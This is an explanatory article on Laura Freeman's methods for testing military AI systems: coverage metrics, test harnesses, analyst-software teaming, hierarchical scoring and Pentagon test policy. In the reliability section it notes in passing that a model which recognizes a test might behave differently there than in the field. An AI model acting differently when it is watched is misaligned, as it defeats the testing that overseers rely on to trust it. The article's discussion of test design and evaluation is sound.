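In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, Cody and Freeman (2023) accept that the usefulness of coverage varies greatly between datasets. They address this by first transforming the data so that examples from different classes lie farther apart. On six public datasets, this improved the measure in 10 of 18 comparisons, made no difference in five and made it worse in three, all three on data about grains of rice. They judged the measure by comparing correctly classified examples with errors. A small group of errors will usually contain fewer combinations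 than a large group of correct answers, however hard the examples are, so group size may account for some of the difference.

Basic coverage also ignores how often each combination appears, so one image of a plane at night over the sea counts as much as 10,000. That makes sense for ordinary software, where a single trial can expose a fault, but a model learns through repetition. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), again including Freeman, therefore measured the frequency of each combination and tested several standard algorithms on skewed training data. In this pilot study, skew sometimes hurt performance and sometimes helped, and adding more data did not always remove its effects.

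### Mapping the operating envelope

Lanus and Freeman propose estimating a model's operating envelope from the combinations of values in its training data. The size of the dataset is a poor substitute for this measure. In *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness for the Department of Defense* (2024), Freeman, Adams and colleagues generated two sets of artificial radio signals with 1.1 million samples each. The set drawn from the full range of frequencies, bandwidths and noise levels covered every pair of values, while the set drawn from narrower ranges covered 17.5% of the pairs.

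Testers also need to choose the right factors to define an envelope, because including irrelevant factors produces gaps that do not matter and leaving out important ones hides real gaps. A 2024 study by Lanus, Freeman and four colleagues used a designed experiment to find the important factors. The team built a test set of satellite images of aircraft that covered every combination of interest. For each combination, it trained a new model from scratch on data that left that combination out, then compared the model's results on test images with and without it. The team kept the size of the training set and the model's design the same throughout.

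In slides for a conference talk, Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) report that landscape type, hour of the day and image resolution affected both precision (the share of detections that are real aircraft) and recall (the share of aircraft that the model finds). Season affected only recall, and camera tilt affected neither. But five factors and two measures make ten tests, any of which could show an effect by chance. A strict correction for this would lower the threshold for significance from 0.05 to 0.005. Landscape and hour would still pass, with p-values of 0.003 or less, but resolution (about 0.03 and 0.02) and season (0.04) would not.

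The slides describe how a commander might use such a map when a unit has a model trained in the desert and a mission in the Arctic. If the model's coverage is good enough, the unit uses it, and if another model covers the Arctic better, the unit uses that one. If there are gaps in particular places, the software alerts a human to look more closely there, and engineers collect or simulate the missing data and retrain the model. The slides give no figure for "enough," and the digit experiment suggests that no single figure would suit every model.

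### Retesting after each change

Filling a gap in the training data can also make a model worse. In the digit study, retraining only on images with new combinations did not improve results, and adding such images to a random sample gave worse results than the random sample alone. Cody and colleagues suggest that isolated odd cases distort the boundaries the network has learned. Sampling more broadly from the regions around those cases did help. Engineers who retrain a model therefore have to check whether it has kept its old abilities as well as whether it has gained the new ones.

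A test harness, the software and data connections used to test a learning component repeatedly within its larger system, makes this cheaper. Cody, Peter Beling and Freeman described the concept in a 2022 conference paper, and Cody's slides explain the reasoning. A high component score does not guarantee mission success, so the harness should also take in information about the platform and its surroundings. For the brigade's drone, this might include altitude, camera settings and weather. After each update, testers could use the same harness to rerun the old tests, add new ones and see which results had changed.

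Freeman and Adams's team built a much simpler prototype. It loads a trained model and a set of test data, then scores the model with standard measures. Their wider design includes a dashboard and lets testers plug in their own software. It can also query a model over a network, so a contractor can have a model tested without revealing its inner workings. They found such a harness fairly easy to build for models that sort inputs into categories. They say more research is needed for generative AI and for whole systems that interact with people and with other changing systems, which are the kind the concept was meant for.

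### Generative AI as tester and as test subject

*The Impact of Generative AI on Test & Evaluation* (2025), by Freeman, John Robert of the Software Engineering Institute and Heather Wojton of IDA, discusses generative AI both as a tool for testing and as a system to be tested. A language model can turn a specification into test cases, invent unusual scenarios, mock up a screen for soldiers to try early in development, and search test logs for the cause of a failure. These uses could help with the gaps that coverage exposes. But if the model used to create a test is similar to the one being tested, both may miss the same conditions.

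Testing generative AI raises the problem of deciding what counts as a correct answer. Open-ended questions may have many good answers, and a false answer can sound plausible. Freeman, Robert and Wojton recommend that experts score the outputs, that attackers try to trick the system, and that testers check whether it admits uncertainty instead of guessing. Freeman and Adams's team adds that the Pentagon should keep private test sets, because developers will probably train future models on anything public.

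The 2025 paper mainly recommends that organizations monitor fielded systems, audit them periodically and retest them when the model or its surroundings change, rather than treat a test as a one-time "rite of passage" before production. It is a position paper with no experiments of its own. The authors disclose that OpenAI's Deep Research tool helped produce the first draft from a webinar transcript. They say they revised it thoroughly and take responsibility for the content.

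One of their examples shows how much evidence a reliability claim can require. They suggest verifying that a vehicle's vision system detects 99.9% of obstacles in varied conditions. By the calculation that gave 29 vehicles for the drone software, again with independent misses, 95% confidence requires 0.999ⁿ to be at most 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

The testers need 2,995 obstacles without a miss. A system twice as good as required, with one miss in 2,000, would pass such a test only about 22% of the time. To make the claim separately for all eight combinations of time, sky and surface in the camera example, they would need almost 24,000 trials. A thousand video frames of the same parked truck would not count as a thousand trials, because a model that misses it in one frame will probably miss it in the next. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in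 the test as in the field, but a model that can recognize a test might behave differently.

### Between the test points

The Pentagon's developmental test office raises a more general objection on its page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*. Testers can't try a complex system in every condition, so they test it at selected points and infer how it will behave between them. This works if they can describe how performance varies. An engineer who has fired a missile at two ranges, for example, can use physics to estimate how it will perform at a range halfway between them. According to the office, machine learning has no underlying theory of this kind, and a small change in the input can change the output drastically, so interpolation is difficult.

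This applies to Freeman's earlier methods too. A regression on test results can pool information across conditions only if performance follows a reasonably simple pattern. The performance of aircraft and sonar often does, but a neural network's may not.

Measuring coverage answers part of the objection. It shows testers where they have data and which untested combinations a mission will involve, so they know when they are extrapolating. It cannot predict what the model will do between two points inside the envelope. The method sorts continuous conditions into bins and treats each bin as uniform, but the office is concerned that two nearly identical images may produce different outputs. The digit network was 49% accurate on "covered" images, which shows how large the remaining uncertainty can be.

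Freeman and Wach hypothesize that testers would need fewer trials if the government could see the model, its training data and its algorithm, but their paper only lays the groundwork for checking this, using hobby drones and video of a soccer match. Whether or not they are right, testers cannot check how well the training data covers a mission unless the developer tells them what the data contained.

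The developmental test office concludes, as Freeman does, that testing has to continue after fielding. Testing then will catch some of the failures interpolation missed, if someone finds out what the right answer was. The brigade would need someone to review a sample of the frames the software did not flag.

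## Trust, human operators and the work for Pentagon test bodies

Whoever reviews those frames becomes part of the system, so testers have to measure that person's performance too. Freeman made this argument about ordinary software before she turned to AI. *Users Are Part of the System* (Freeman, Avery and Wojton, 2017) discusses how to include users in a designed experiment. It notes that a program may behave identically every time by itself, but its results vary once error-prone people use it over unpredictable networks. From 2020 to 2021, MITRE funded a project of Freeman's on metrics for human-agent teaming, in which people and software share a task.

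### Testing the analyst and the software together

To learn whether the analyst works well with the brigade's model, testers would need to measure more than the model's accuracy. They would also need to record the outcome of the task (how many real vehicles the analyst reports, and how fast), the analyst's workload, and whether the analyst relies on the model when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong.

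Suppose three analysts each check the same 200 video clips. The software labels each clip "vehicle" or "no vehicle" and is right on 180 of them. Each analyst can accept or reverse each answer.

| Analyst | Right answers accepted (of 180) | Wrong answers reversed (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 180 | 0 | 180 (90%) |
| Checks selectively | 171 | 15 | 186 (93%) |
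| Distrusts the software | 144 | 18 | 162 (81%) |

The distrustful analyst catches the most errors and still makes the fewest correct decisions. If the software is right with probability *p*, and the analyst reverses a share *f* of its right answers and a share *c* of its wrong ones, the pair does better than the software alone only when

(1 − *p*)*c* > *pf*

*c* has to be more than nine times *f* at 90% accuracy, and more than 99 times *f* at 99%. At 99%, an analyst who wrongly reversed even 1 right answer in 50 could not improve on the software. This count weights all errors equally, though, and a brigade that feared missing a tank might accept many extra false alarms.

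Testers should vary the workload as well as measure it, because an analyst who checks carefully at 10 clips an hour may accept everything at 100. They would also need more than a few analysts, since they can learn little from 600 decisions by three people about how a fourth would behave. To compare the same analyst with and without the software, they would need fresh clips of similar difficulty, because people remember what they have seen.

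### Human-like output and justified trust

Under the definition in one of the 2021 assurance papers Freeman co-wrote, an output is trustworthy if it could have come from a human. This has some merit because people have long experience of each other's mistakes. An analyst might know to check whether software has confused a truck with a tank at dusk, but a model that reports a tank in an empty field is harder to guard against.

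But the definition can pass false outputs and fail correct ones. The mistake about the truck passes because a person could easily have made it. A correct detection based on a pattern too faint for any analyst to notice would fail. Human-like errors may also be more dangerous than other errors, because they look reasonable.

Justified trust depends on evidence about the system and the conditions of use. The brigade might have good reason to rely on the software over open desert but none over snowy forest, although the alerts look the same on the screen. Justified trust also depends on whether analysts know the software's operating envelope, because they can't take its limits into account if no one has told them.

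*Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)* (Freeman and Kerr, 2023) reports a small pilot, the closest thing to an experiment on this in Freeman's Pentagon work. Geoffrey Kerr, a colleague at Virginia Tech, co-led the project. The team built versions of a standard image classifier with known faults, then asked people who were not AI experts to choose one for a task in which some errors mattered more than others. The pilot compared two displays of each model's behavior: a t-SNE plot, which places items the model treats as similar close together, and a chart called a mistake structure matrix.

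People picked the right model more often with the matrix. They said they had relied on the accuracy figures printed alongside, but those figures were the same with both displays. Freeman and Kerr infer that the participants overestimated their ability to interpret numbers. The participants may also not have known what had influenced them. Either way, watching users choose a model is much more informative than asking whether they understand it. The pilot's sample was small, the work had begun only that June, and the team was still recruiting for the full experiment. The 2024 report has no section on the experiment. The pilot also tested only how people select a model, so it provides little evidence about whether an operator would later know when to overrule it.

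### Which mistakes matter

The pilot assumed that some errors are worse than others, but a simple accuracy score counts them all equally. In their 2024 report, Freeman and Kerr describe an alternative called hierarchical scoring, which Freeman developed with Daniel Wolodkin and Erin Lanus. It arranges the possible answers in a tree and gives partial credit for near misses.

In a simple version for the brigade, "vehicle" might branch into "military" and "civilian," with "tank" and "troop carrier" under the first and "bus" and "truck" under the second. Mistaking a tank for a bus scores worse than mistaking it for a troop carrier, because "bus" is four steps from "tank" along the branches and "troop carrier" is two. The cautious answer "military" is one step away. More complex versions give the branches different weights.

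The team tried five scoring rules on four imaginary classifiers. One was always right, one was as wrong as possible, one tended to stop at a broad category, and one tended to be more specific than the true label. With the two rules most sensitive to the weights, larger weights near the top of the tree favored the overly specific classifier, and larger weights near the bottom favored the one that tended to stop at a broad category. Because the weights can determine which model scores best, the brigade should set them before the test. Otherwise, a developer could choose weights that favor its product. Freeman and Kerr say the scores still need validation on real data.

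### Taking back control

An analyst who rightly doubts the software also needs a way to act on that doubt. Freeman, Tyler Cody and Peter Beling studied this problem using systems theoretic process analysis, a safety method that traces how chains of events could lead to a loss. Their case study was a drone whose operator must be able to disengage the AI. They examined jamming, enemy deception of the sensors and communication failures, and suggested backup systems, better operator controls and tests against a simulated adversary. Testers could start trials from the dangerous states the analysis identified.

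Freeman and Kerr call the study a rough sketch. They argue that commanders need not trade off the mission against the Pentagon's ethical principles if a human can always take over. But jamming could cut off the drone's operator when the operator is most needed, and switching off the brigade's software would leave much of the video unwatched. A test of the disengage button should therefore measure how well people do the job after they press it.

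### From Project Maven to a working tool

Several of Freeman's methods for testing AI come from Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for applying computer vision to military imagery. Her research on testing for Maven ran from 2019 to 2022 with $750,000 in funding. According to Freeman and Kerr, it produced the technique of retraining a model with one condition left out. The team first tried this on restricted radar images, then ran the satellite-image experiment so that it could publish the method.

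That experiment involved 31 models and included a made-up factor with random values. Leaving out levels of the real factors had a significant effect overall, while leaving out levels of the random one did not. This comparison helps guard against reading patterns into noise, but the weaker individual results, such as the one for season, remain in doubt.

The method's main limitation is the number of models it requires. With ten factors at three levels each, leaving out one level at a time takes 30 models. Leaving out every pair of levels takes 45 × 9 = 405, and every triple takes 120 × 27 = 3,240. Freeman and Kerr suggest withholding several combinations at once, as designed experiments often do, although testers then sometimes can't tell which combination caused a drop in performance.

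The Maven research also produced academic code for measuring coverage. The operational test office's cyber assessment program paid for much of the work to turn it into a package called CODEX, and the team delivered the package and tutorials at a workshop for testers in September 2024.

### Fast-track weapons

The operational test office started a larger collaboration in September 2022 with the Acquisition Innovation Research Center, a group of universities led by the Stevens Institute of Technology. Freeman and Kerr ran two projects, one on fast-track ("middle-tier") acquisition and one on AI and other systems that keep changing. They soon combined the projects, and ten research organizations took part in the first year and seven in the second.

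For fast-track programs, one question was how to use data from every stage of testing. The Bayesian approach from Freeman's earlier Stryker study can give old data less weight. If *D*₁ is the developmental data, *D*₂ the operational data and θ the failure rate, then

p(θ | D₁, D₂) ∝ p(θ) × L(θ; D₁)^δ × L(θ; D₂)

Here p(θ) is the starting estimate, L measures how well a failure rate fits the data, and δ runs from 0 (ignore the old data) to 1 (count it fully). Suppose a vehicle breaks down 4 times in 4,000 miles of developmental testing and 4 times in 1,000 miles of operational testing. With δ = 0.25, the developmental data count as 1 breakdown in 1,000 miles. If the starting estimate has almost no effect, the combined rate is 5 breakdowns in 2,000 miles, or one every 400 miles. The operational data alone give one every 250 miles, and counting both sets fully gives one every 625.

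So the choice of δ can determine whether a vehicle passes. The team compared fixed weights with a method that estimates δ from the data, which requires fewer assumptions but much more computation. It also studied how many miles of Stryker testing the Army could have avoided by stopping once the answer was clear. Freeman and Kerr recommend the approach but warn that testers must be able to defend their assumptions. By 2024 the team had built web applications that let testers run such analyses without writing code.

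The team also studied how to test weapons from different services that have to fight together. It held three workshops in the first year, and the number of participating organizations grew from 10 to 26. The participants concluded that the Pentagon needed a joint test office with its own authority and money. Three more workshops in 2024 produced a reference design and a simulated trial of the process. Freeman and Kerr's recommendations that year still included finding a way to pay for it and running pilots.

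### AI and systems that keep changing

Freeman and Kerr (2023), in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Continuously Evolving Systems*, asked what was missing from operational testing of AI. The team produced a framework for assessing risk over a system's life, a map of the questions testers should ask from planning to retirement, and a survey of more than 200 papers. The survey found that academic research mostly concerns what the military would call developmental testing, with much less on the later stages, when a model is part of a larger system and soldiers are using it.

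On August 24, 2023, Cody and Freeman presented the Test, Evaluation, and Assurance of Learning Framework (TEA-LEAF) at the operational test office's workshop on frameworks for testing AI and autonomous systems. It appears to be the risk framework from the report, or close to it. The report's framework covers the training process and the support a model needs in the field, and treats tests as a way to reduce risks in both. A tester could use it to ask who would notice if new training data were mislabeled. It helps testers identify what to test, but not decide how much evidence is enough.

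The 2024 research tried out more specific methods. In one study, the team tested a car's vision system entirely in simulation, mixing cheap, crude simulations with expensive, realistic ones. After each test, an algorithm picked the next one by weighing its cost against how much it would reduce uncertainty about the requirements. The mixed plan reached the target with 17 tests at a cost of 1.61 units. Using only the most realistic simulation took 10 tests but cost 4.34 units, so the mixed plan was 63% cheaper. Picking tests at random took 12 tests and cost 3.07 units. The method needs an estimate of how often each simulation gives the same result as the real system, and if that estimate is too high for the crude simulations, the plan will reach its target too early.

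For a study of electronic warfare systems that learn, researchers spoke to people at seven test facilities and in three weapons programs. Some developers doubted that the facilities could create a realistic enough environment, and all three programs had begun flight tests or were about to. Flight tests are realistic but less rigorous than facility tests can be. The facilities were booked all year, and a typical test got a few weeks and a couple of thousand runs. Freeman and Kerr recommend adaptive designs, in which the results so far determine the next runs. Unlike the designs Freeman promoted at IDA, which fix the runs in advance, adaptive designs require a rule for when to stop.

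### What reached Pentagon policy

Freeman and Kerr count 71 publications and products for the second year. The list includes papers and software, but also briefings and workshops that team members only attended, so it measures activity better than influence.

The evidence on policy is firmer. In 2023 the team recommended using its risk framework, question map and survey in the next stage of policy development. By 2024 it had reviewed and edited six policy documents for the operational test office. In April 2024 Freeman was technical reviewer for the test office's response to the Pentagon AI office's comments on a draft manual, and in May she was technical reviewer for plans for guides to three of the new policies. She and Kerr write that the test office had put many of their recommendations into forthcoming guidance. This is the team's own account to its sponsor, and it doesn't specify which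 recommendations went into which passages, but it does show that Freeman had a direct part in the revision.

Her connection to other offices is looser. The developmental test office sent people to a June 2024 workshop that her team hosted, but the subject was digital test plans. Their attendance isn't evidence that her team was a source for the office's February 2025 guidebook on AI, even where the two agree. Her team also can't be assumed to be the source of the Army's move to continuous evaluation in 2026. Many people had recommended testing after fielding by then, and the Army could have got the idea from any of them or from its own experience.

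### The operational test office after 2024

Freeman presented the work at a research review in November 2024, under the title *Digital Engineering for Test and Evaluation*, with the operational test office still listed as sponsor. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He argued that it did redundant work that slowed weapons delivery, and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee major programs properly.

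The order came too late to interrupt the two research center projects, which had finished in September 2024, but it could do more harm to the planned follow-up work. Freeman and Kerr had written that testers still needed training materials, testbeds and worked examples before they could use the research, and they had looked to the office to promote them. A smaller staff has less capacity to do that, but more reason to want methods that get more out of each test, if someone has time to learn them.
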